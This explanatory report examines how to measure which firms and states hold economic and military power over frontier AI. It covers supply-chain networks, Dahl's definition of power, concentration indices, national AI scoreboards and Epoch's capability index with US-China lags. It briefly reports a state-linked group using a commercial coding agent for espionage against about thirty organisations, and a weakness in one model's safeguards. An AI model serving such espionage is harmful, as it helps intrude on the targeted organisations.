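# Measuring who holds economic and military power over frontier AI

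## What is being measured: actors, capability and control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or look for a way into a computer network, unlike the narrower systems that security products have used for years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) counts Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini among the frontier models. All four come from American companies. The other developers near that level are in China and include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Almost everyone else rents or downloads models from these two countries.

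To measure who holds power over frontier AI models, we must first specify which actors we mean, what they have power to do, and what would show that they have it. Nvidia ranks high if the measure is chips sold, but a government department that builds no models can outrank it if the measure is legal authority to halt one.

### From the chip to the user

Completing a task with frontier AI depends on several kinds of organisation. Among the chip suppliers, Nvidia and AMD design processors, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. Cloud owners such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud buy the chips in bulk and rent out the processing capacity, or compute. Model developers use compute and data to train a model, which means setting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. An integrator builds the model into a product, such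 as a coding tool or an analyst's workstation, and the user gives it work. A state with jurisdiction over these actors can license, subsidise or forbid their activities, and can buy what they produce.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the supply chain as a network in which each organisation is a point and arrows run from suppliers ("upstream") to those who rely on them ("downstream"). It draws on more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted the relationships from these documents, and 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained after filtering. Many actors appear in several places in the network. OpenAI distributes its models through Google Cloud, though Google sells a rival model, and the Chinese company ByteDance has reached OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft Azure. Either OpenAI or Microsoft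 could have cut off ByteDance's access through Azure.

It is also unclear which organizations to count as one actor. Google DeepMind is a laboratory owned by Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Cen and colleagues merge all three for their analysis but accept that other users of the data may want to separate them. The choice affects the results, because merging gives one firm a larger share of whatever is measured. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, so a ranking that merges DeepMind with Google but lists Amazon and Anthropic separately relies on a judgment about who controls whom. A defensible rule is to merge companies when one owns the other outright, and to list them separately when one holds only a minority stake in the other, noting the stake.

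The search behind the map started from 36 model developers and used mostly English-language public sources. As a result, the map is densest around large developers, misses private deals, and doesn't include any classified contracts.

### Power as a relation

A supply link does not by itself give the supplier power. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, gives the definition that most later work starts from: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner commands drivers to keep to the right and they obey, he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the same drivers to the left does have power over them.

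Dahl turned this into a quantity:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it when A does not act. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if the teacher threatens to fail him. The teacher's power over the student in that matter, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the threat changes nothing, M is zero and the teacher has no such power, whatever the teacher's position.

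Dahl distinguished the base of power (the resources A can draw on), the means (the orders, threats or promises through which A uses them), the scope (what B does in response) and the amount, which is M. The base has no effect unless A uses it. He also required some connection between A and B. An analyst can use a supply-chain map to rule out pairs of actors with no link between them, but not to find p₁ or p₂.

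Most published figures on AI describe resources such as chips, money, models and researchers. The international relations scholar David Baldwin warned for decades against treating measures of resources as measures of power. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, he preferred to explain a strong state's failure to get its way as a mismatch between its resources and the situation, like holding a good bridge hand in a game of poker, whereas observers tend to blame the state for using its resources badly. A resource that works in one setting may be useless or even harmful in another. For example, a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would lose the election.

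Baldwin also objected to measuring power as a single number. Economists can add the price of a car to the price of a haircut because both are in money, but politics has no common unit. Baldwin observes in *Power and International Relations* that Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse. There is no agreed way to combine the two into a total for either country. He advised researchers to stop looking for overall power and measure its distribution issue by issue. Dahl had already made the same point with an everyday example. He could get ten students to a Friday examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could keep about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more power.

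Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, applies these warnings to the dashboards that governments now use. When Nigeria revised its statistics in 2014, its measured GDP rose by 89 per cent, but nobody supposed that the country had become nearly twice as powerful. Kitchen, following the philosopher Peter Morriss, uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for mistaking a resource for power. The opposite mistake, the "exercise fallacy", is to equate power with success. The United States, for example, lost in Vietnam although it was not the weaker side. On a strict reading, power is therefore a probability, so a single victory or defeat is weak evidence of it.

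There are serious arguments for counting resources. Beckley agrees in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead, but proposes correcting them by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. AI companies' revenue also looks different after deducting what they owe for compute. Even Baldwin accepts that, other things being equal, a country with a large GDP can probably influence more people on more issues than a country with a small one. Resource figures are also available every quarter, while Dahl's probabilities almost never are. It makes sense to use resource figures to show what an actor can do within one field, and to look for the rest in contracts, laws and cases where somebody refused.

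### Capability without control, and control without capability

Capability is what an actor can get done with AI in a domain, or field of use. Control is the ability to permit, direct, refuse or withdraw a use of AI, whoever carries it out.

A software company that rents a frontier model has capability without control. Its staff may do excellent work with the model, but when customers reach a model over the internet, its weights stay on the developer's servers, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The company also can't easily switch models, because applications that fit one model's peculiarities are costly to move to another, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

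A regulator can be in the opposite position, as the US government was in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their operations stopped in the middle of tasks. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners for the more specialised of the two models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The government had meanwhile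 asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), published by the broadcaster DW.

The episode comes unusually close to supplying both of Dahl's probabilities. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account Rozenshtein relays, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. After the letter, the company complied within hours while publicly disputing the reasons. One case cannot establish a probability, but M was plainly high for this order to this firm. The base of the administration's power was export-control law and did not involve chips or researchers.

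Some of the influence may have started further up the supply chain, since Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its compute, reportedly demonstrated the weakness to the government. The case may resemble Dahl's example of a company president whose announcements are always obeyed, but who turns out to be announcing policies that the head of sales proposed to him beforehand. The legal basis is also weaker than the quick compliance suggests. Export controls had never before governed access to an AI model, and it is doubtful whether a foreigner's remote use of one counts as an export.

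Control was also imprecise, since an order about foreigners took the models away from Americans too. And it only works if there is a server to switch off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies, even if ordered to. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of encryption, which the government had largely abandoned by 2000. They still conclude that whoever produces the frontier controls it, since a state can block its companies' future releases, open or closed. That is reasonable for states but wrong for firms, since Anthropic had produced Fable 5 and could not keep it running.

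### Why firms and states need separate rankings

*The AI Balance of Power*, written by Segal for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. GPU cluster performance measures how much work linked AI chips can do together. American companies own much of the American share, so a table that lists both the United States and Amazon counts Amazon's chips twice. A table that leaves out companies does not show whether the American share belongs to one owner or to twenty.

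Careful measurement could fix double counting, but it can't remove the difference in kind between companies and states. A company can refuse a customer, raise a price or redesign a product, while a state can legislate, prohibit and go to war. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch, in which states can still regulate markets and restrict strategic inputs but their authority no longer lines up with the sources of power that matter most. Spending fits this description. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, compared with more than $109 billion of American private investment in 2024. A state can therefore have little ability to build frontier AI but great ability to forbid it, and a single averaged score would hide both facts.

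Crediting every state with whatever its companies can do would also be a mistake. Segal judges that the Communist Party commands China's companies, even where their interests differ from its own. He finds no settled balance between government and companies in the United States, where the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Adding companies' capability to their home state's would therefore overstate the US government's control more than the Chinese government's. Companies do not form a bloc either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) finds no single centre of control over frontier AI and notes that an agreement among the leading laboratories would not bind any other developer.

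### Two domains and four cells

A domain is the field of use in which power is measured. Baldwin calls this "scope" and uses "domain" for the actors over whom power is held. The economic domain covers uses of AI to produce or sell goods and services, or to save labour. The military domain covers uses by or for armed forces and intelligence services, chiefly cyber operations, target selection and intelligence analysis.

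Since the same model serves both economic and military purposes, each use has to be classified separately. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's commercial coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations for espionage. Any fee for the agent belongs in the economic domain, while the espionage belongs in the military one.

Cyber defence is harder to classify as economic or military, because finding and repairing a software flaw is the same technical act in a bank and in a defence ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country without access to frontier models suffers both weaker protection and lost productivity. A workable rule is to classify each use by who directs the work and for what purpose. The use is economic when a bank guards its own accounts or a private electricity company chooses to buy protection, however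 much the government cares about the grid. It is military when an armed force defends its networks or a state directs the defence of that same grid against a foreign attacker, even if a contractor does the work. Test scores for hacking skill count as evidence of military capability, and sales of security software count as economic revenue.

Crossing the two domains with capability and control gives four cells:

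| | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Economic domain** | What an actor earns or produces with frontier AI: revenue, market share, productivity | Who can set the terms of commercial use, refuse a customer or withdraw a model |
| **Military domain** | What an actor can do with AI in cyber operations, targeting and intelligence | Who can permit, direct, refuse or withdraw a military use |

Each cell contains one ranking of firms and another of states. These rankings will not be equally exact. Kitchen observes that adding up capabilities within a domain works best where the parts have prices, as most parts of economic capability do. Ships, satellites and cyber units have no common unit of measurement unless the analyst first specifies the kind of conflict expected, so evidence on military capability tends to come as results on particular tasks. A ranking in one row also cannot replace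 a missing one in the other. Baldwin found political resources much harder to convert than money, so an economic leader's military standing needs separate evidence.

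## Formulas for concentration, polarity and combined scores

A ranking doesn't show how far the first actor is ahead of the second, or how much the leaders hold between them. Economists developed formulas to measure both in industries, and political scientists adapted them to study states. The formulas all start from each actor's share of a measured total. The results depend far less on the arithmetic, which is simple, than on what the analyst counts and whom the analyst treats as one actor.

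### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Suppose four developers account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a year's model releases. Draw two releases at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. The chance that both come from the largest developer is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Doing the same for the others and adding up gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. This sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities multiply by 10,000:

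HHI = 10,000 × Σsᵢ²

Here sᵢ is actor i's share, written as a fraction. The example scores 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, trace the same sum, under other names, through measures of religious diversity, legislative fragmentation and the mix of languages in a population.

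The effective number makes the index easier to interpret. It is 10,000 divided by the HHI, and it gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same concentration. If N actors are the same size, each has a share of 1/N, so the sum of squared shares is N × (1/N)² = 1/N, and its reciprocal is N. In the example, the effective number is 3.3. American agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. That threshold corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. Under the agencies' 2010 guidelines, it was 2,500, or four equal firms.

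Because the shares are squared, the index depends mostly on the largest actors. The leader's share must lie between Σs² and √(Σs²), so when Σs² is 0.30, the leader holds between 30 and about 55 per cent.

Merging two actors with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab to the HHI. If the second and third developers in the example turn out to have the same owner, the index rises by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 4,200. Decisions such as whether to count Anthropic and Amazon as one actor can therefore matter more than small errors in the data. The index does not depend on who holds which share, so it would stay the same if the United States and China swapped shares.

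### Why concentration is not market power

Market power is the ability to hold a price above cost. Economists measure it with the Lerner index, (price − marginal cost) / price, where marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. One textbook case connects it to the HHI. If firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to supply, their average margin, weighted by share, is

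L = Σs² / ε

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With Σs² at 0.30, the margin is 20 per cent if ε is 1.5, but only 10 per cent if ε is 3. So even where the formula holds, the same concentration can go with very different margins. Frontier AI also breaks the assumptions, since models differ from one another and some developers give their weights away.

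Akimitsu relays further cautions from the economics of competition. Concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. A firm with a large share may still be unable to raise its price if rivals can enter easily or its buyers are powerful. Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally. Another found that the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrowly defined markets.

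Market concentration is even weaker evidence of control than of power over prices. For example, the Commerce Department had no share of any model market when its order took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

### The Ray-Singer index for states

The political scientists Ray and Singer needed a slightly different measure because they were comparing the major powers from year to year between 1816 and 1965, and the number of major powers varied between five and eight. The lowest possible HHI (Σs²) is 1/N, where N is the number of states, so it is 0.20 for five equal states and 0.125 for eight. Part of any change in the HHI may therefore come only from a change in the number of states.

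Ray and Singer give an example in which five states hold 20 per cent each. Ten more states then join with 0.1 per cent each, leaving the original five with 19.8 per cent each. The HHI falls from 2,000 to 1,960, indicating slightly lower concentration. That is sensible for an industry, since ten new firms have entered the market, but odd for a system of states in which ten of the fifteen members have almost nothing.

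The better-known Gini coefficient has the opposite weakness. If each of the four developers above were split into two equal halves, the HHI would fall from 3,000 to 1,500, but the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.25 because the top quarter of the actors would still hold 40 per cent.

Ray and Singer's solution was to measure how far the shares stray from equality, as a proportion of how far they could stray. The squared distances from an equal share add up to

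Σ(s − 1/N)² = Σs² − 1/N

When one state holds everything, this reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N. Dividing the first by the second and taking the square root gives the index:

C = √[(Σs² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

This formula equals the standard deviation of the shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that N. It runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single owner, whatever the size of the group. In the example of the ten newcomers, C rises from 0 to 0.37.

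This comparability makes the choice of N very important, because members with no share still raise the score. Historians broadly agree on who the major powers were in the nineteenth century, but nobody has drawn up such a list for AI.

### The same releases by developer and by country

Akimitsu's figures for frontier models show how much the HHI depends on how releases are grouped. They come from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, which lists 164 releases in 2025. Grouped by developer, the releases have an HHI of around 490, the same as if about 20 developers had equal shares. With an HHI that low, no developer can have had more than 22 per cent of the releases.

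The result reverses when releases are grouped by country. Akimitsu counts 79 Chinese releases and 68 American ones, or 48 and 41 per cent. The squares of these two shares sum to 2,304 + 1,681 = 3,985, or 4,040 with unrounded shares. The other 17 releases would add at most 107 points, if they all came from one country. The effective number of countries is therefore about 2.4 or 2.5.

Both figures are correct. The developer figure is relevant to a customer who wants to know how many companies to choose from, and the country figure is the right one for questions about jurisdiction, such as how many governments could block most new releases. The country figure does not mean that there are only two owners.

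The country index was 2,977 in 2023 and 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 value implies that one country made at least 55 per cent of the releases, but it covers only 23 models up to July, so a few more releases could change it substantially.

The result also depends on which releases are counted. ČT24's *Čína dotáhla USA ve vývoji AI, hlásí Stanfordova univerzita* reports that Stanford University's count for 2025 has 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, which puts the two countries in the opposite order. Stanford has used Epoch AI's data for such counts before, so the difference probably lies in which models qualify. A simple count also gives a minor model the same weight as a company's flagship.

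The Ray-Singer index for Akimitsu's counts depends almost entirely on N, the number of states in the system. If only the United States and China belong, they hold 54 and 46 per cent of their joint total and C is 0.07, close to perfect equality. If all 193 members of the United Nations belong, C is between 0.63 and 0.64. Readers can therefore learn very little from either value without the list of members.

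### Counting poles

Polarity is the number of actors so far ahead of the rest that they shape the whole system. A system with one such actor is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with several multipolar. Scholars usually count these actors by judgement, comparing states on several resources together, such as population, economic output and armed forces, and looking for the point in the ranking where the next state is much weaker.

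Another approach is to set a threshold. The Asia Power Index, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, scores 27 countries and territories out of 100 and calls those above 40 major powers. India passed 40 in 2025, according to The EurAsian Times (2026). In the 2026 edition, the United States scored 78.9, China 73.6 and India 40.5, as reported in The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US, upsetting Asia's power balance* (2026). There are at least three major powers by this threshold, but the gaps between scores suggest two poles, since China is about 5 points behind the United States and 33 ahead of India. India could also lose its major-power status by dropping half a point, even though such a small drop would hardly change anything in Asia.

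International Futures, a forecasting system at the University of Denver, calculates the Ray-Singer index among the great powers instead of counting poles. This is more systematic, but a concentration index cannot replace a count of poles. A system with shares of 48, 41 and 11 per cent has two poles. A system in which one actor has 60 per cent and five others have 8 per cent each has one pole, yet the effective numbers of the two systems are nearly the same, at 2.4 and 2.6. Any index therefore needs to be reported with the leader's share and the gap to the runner-up.

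### National power, gross and net

Before anyone can compute a state's share of power, someone has to decide what power consists of. Hohn (2011) catalogued 69 formulas for it, the oldest from 1741. The most widely used is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), from a research project called Correlates of War. It takes a state's share of six totals and averages them:

CINC = (military personnel + military spending + energy use + iron and steel output + total population + urban population) / 6

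Military, industrial and demographic resources thus count for a third each. A state with 30 per cent of the world's military resources and nothing else would score 10 per cent, as would a state with 30 per cent of the world's energy use and steel but no army. The components are more useful than the average for comparing domains. Bunyavejchewin, Thavornyutikarn and colleagues therefore applied the method to the military indicators alone in *Measuring the concentration of military power in the international geopolitical system*.

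*Measuring national power* (2004) showed mathematically that averaging shares also creates errors in the scores when members of the comparison group are added or removed. In an invented example, state A has 60 units of steel and 45 soldiers, and B has 40 units and 55 soldiers. A's average share is 52.5 per cent and B's is 47.5. Then C joins, with 200 units of steel and no army. A's share of steel falls to 20 per cent and B's to 13.3, while their shares of soldiers stay the same. B now leads A by 34.2 to 32.5, although neither has gained or lost any steel or soldiers. An AI scoreboard could have the same problem if a country that is strong in chips and weak in everything else were added.

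Beckley argues for measuring power by net rather than gross resources, and his argument applies to CINC as well as to GDP. Gross measures overstate the strength of poor, populous countries because they don't deduct what a country spends on policing, protecting and providing for its people. China lost the Opium Wars despite having more than twice Britain's GDP and defence budget, and an army of 800,000 against a British expedition of 7,000. Beckley finds that net resources predict the outcomes of wars and disputes better than gross resources.

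No data exist to work out these costs for many countries over long periods, so Beckley uses a stand-in, which a reviewer sets out in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

If two countries each have a GDP of 100, but one has 10 people and the other 100, the first scores 1,000 and the second 100.

Beckley's formula doesn't actually subtract anything. It equals GDP squared divided by population, so a country that lost a third of its people but kept its output would become 50 per cent more powerful, which is hard to believe. Gross size may also matter more than usual in frontier AI, because a state only has to pay for a few very large projects rather than equip its whole population, and a big economy can do that even if its people are poor. China's position in the release counts fits this reading better than Beckley's. The Lowy Institute uses both forecast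 GDP and Beckley's product to estimate countries' future economic resources.

### How a scoreboard for AI is made

National AI scoreboards use the same method as general power indices. Their makers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, weight them and add them up. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is the best documented. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that scores 36 countries on 42 indicators, in eight groups such as research, economy and infrastructure.

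An indicator had to be relevant, accurate, traceable and available for many countries over many years. The last condition excluded some of the most interesting candidates, including the percentage of businesses that use AI, which surveys measured in too few countries. None of the 42 indicators chosen is military, and some are easy to collect but only loosely connected to power, such as the number of AI degree courses taught in English and the tone of social media posts about AI.

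To put dollars, patents and degree courses on one scale, the tool uses min-max normalisation:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The leader on each indicator gets 100 and the last country gets 0. If the leader pulls further ahead, the countries in between lose points even if their own figures haven't fallen. Scores also depend on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Infobae's *Cuáles son los 36 países que están liderando el desarrollo* (2026), which adds that the Chinese figure leaves out much state money. If the lowest country invested $0.1 billion, China would score 4 out of 100 on the tool's linear scale and 61 on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as an equal step.

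Four senior members of the Stanford team each rated every indicator and every group from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median ratings as weights, which users can change. The raters considered education and responsible AI important but marked them down because the data covered some countries better than others, so a low weight can mean either that something matters little or that few countries report it. Where a country has no figure, the tool fills in the median of the others, which overstates weak countries and understates strong ones. Fattorini and colleagues left it to future versions to add a feature for testing other ways of filling the gaps.

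Such choices affect the results. On 2023 data, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21. On 2024 data, the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, while the United Kingdom fell to fifth with 16.64. The American lead over China grew by about 12 points, but *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) had also revised and reduced the set of indicators. The published totals do not show how much of the growth came from that revision and how much from changes in the countries themselves.

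China has its own index, made by the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China with Peking University. It covers 46 countries with 41 indicators, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. It put the American lead at 19.96 points for 2024, less than half of the 41.65 in Stanford's index, and at 17.95 for 2025. The index is not simply flattering to China, since the institute itself says that the country still trails in computing capacity and highly cited research.

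| Index | What it scores | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | AI activity, 2024 data | 78.60 | 36.95 | Infobae |
| Global AI Innovation Index 2026 | AI innovation, 2025 data | 78.44 | 60.49 | 刘 |
| Asia Power Index 2026 | General power in Asia | 78.9 | 73.6 | The Straits Times |

The American score is almost the same in all three, while China's ranges from 37 to 74. Points on one scale do not convert into points on another, so an average of these rows would not be meaningful. The United States ranks first and China second in every row.

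The Asia Power Index is useful here because it covers both economic and military power and publishes its weights. It is not about AI, although its 131 indicators include supercomputers and cyber capabilities. Lowy Institute's *What is Power?* assigns 17.5 per cent each to economic and military capability, 15 per cent to economic relationships, and 10 per cent each to defence networks, resilience, future resources, diplomatic influence and cultural influence. The institute tested how sensitive the ranking is and concluded that the data affect it more than the weights do.

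That is plausible for this index, since the United States leads in six of the eight measures, and those six carry 75 per cent of the weight. It would not hold for two actors with more evenly divided strengths. A total can also hide changes within a domain. The Lowy Institute (2024) described overall American power as resilient even though the United States had lost ground to China in military capability over six years.

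The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would start from relations between actors instead of national resources. It would compare groups such as technology companies, academia and civil society, using Dahl's bases, means, scope and amount of power. It would also record what one actor gives up to influence another, and what the other would lose by refusing. The proposal recommends setting the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The index has no scores yet. It comes closer than the national scoreboards to measuring control, but it would still produce an aggregate, so Baldwin's objection that power has no common unit would apply to it too.

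### What a single total hides

Take two invented actors. A scores 90 in the economic domain and 60 in the military one, and B scores 70 and 85.

| Weights (economic / military) | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 75 | 77.5 | B |
| 60 / 40 | 78 | 76 | A |

If w is the weight on the economic domain, A leads when 90w + 60(1 − w) > 70w + 85(1 − w), that is, when w is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. No fact about A or B can settle whether the right weight is 50 or 60 per cent. One economic point makes up for one military point at 50/50 and for one and a half at 60/40.

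A sensitivity test should report this threshold along with the total. If reasonable people might set the economic weight anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, A leads in only about a fifth of that range. A fair summary is that B usually leads, but not if economic strength counts for much more. The test should also drop each indicator in turn, try another scale and change how missing data are treated.

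A weighted total of economic and military scores adds nothing to the separate scores when one actor leads in both domains, because that actor ranks first under any weights. If each of two actors leads in one domain, which one ranks first depends on the weights. It is better to keep the two scores separate and compare them directly, for instance by measuring how far the economic and military shares overlap.

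## Models and chips: the capability both domains draw on

A bank automating its paperwork and an intelligence service sifting intercepted messages may rent the same model, running on the same kind of chip. Models and chips therefore contribute to both economic and military power, and there is better evidence on them than on most of their uses. An actor's best model determines how hard a task one copy can complete, and the actor's compute determines how many copies it can run at once and how soon it can train a better model.

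### Putting many tests on one scale

Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks. A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they get nearly everything right, and older models score close to zero on newer tests that still challenge the leading ones. So very few tests allow a direct comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 connect all the others. The current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped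 curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The same improvement in the model would therefore appear as a gain of 20 points on one leaderboard and 47 on the other.

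A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once, without using information about release dates, developers or compute. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent, and publishes a 90 per cent range with each estimate.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and every other score follows from those two. As with degrees Celsius, the differences between scores are meaningful but their ratios are not. Epoch AI explains that a 10-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of software tasks that a model could complete with a 50% success rate.

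Some of the index's weaknesses affect comparisons between countries. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the curves. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in one release and 146.5 in a later one. A single number also hides specialisation. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four capabilities instead of one, partly because Epoch AI's own analysis had found a second pattern in the scores besides general ability. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber skills.

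### From a score gap to a lag

A gap of 8 ECI points is hard to interpret, so Epoch AI also expresses it in time. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The time between the two dates is that day's lag.

In the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, for example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. The American record had stood at about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. It was also 6.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had reached 157.7 in March. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. The lag grows by one day each day until the follower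 releases a better model, so a sudden American advance barely affects it until months later.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

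Epoch AI ran a similar calculation comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. Open-weight models were four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models and the four-month lag for open-weight models aren't directly comparable, because they cover different periods and use different rules for when a model has caught up. Open-weight models can't be closer to the frontier than Chinese ones as a general matter, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. For the open-closed lag, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring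 the open model's index estimate to be higher than the closed model's would have lengthened the lag from four months to six.

### Where the lags stand now

For a few days in July 2026, the United States seemed to have lost its lead in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, and finished above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's text ranking while costing 40 per cent less. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

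Kimi K3 did less well on harder tests. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it got about 39 per cent right, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi reported that a preliminary, unofficial ECI for the model lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and estimated a lag of at least four months and more likely six. Kimi K3 was thus about as good as past Chinese progress would have predicted, but unusually strong at frontend coding.

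Estimates of the US-China lag from 2026 mostly fall between six and nine months:

| When | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| July | Kimi K3, thezvi's estimate | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| October | General lead, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank | about 6.5 months |
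| November | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. But CAISI's private tests have an advantage because developers cannot tune their models to them. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as level with recent American models, while CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

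The November figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which adds that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese developers lose access to rented chips and the outputs of American models. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap is due to tests Artificial Analysis had recently added, on which Chinese models do worse.

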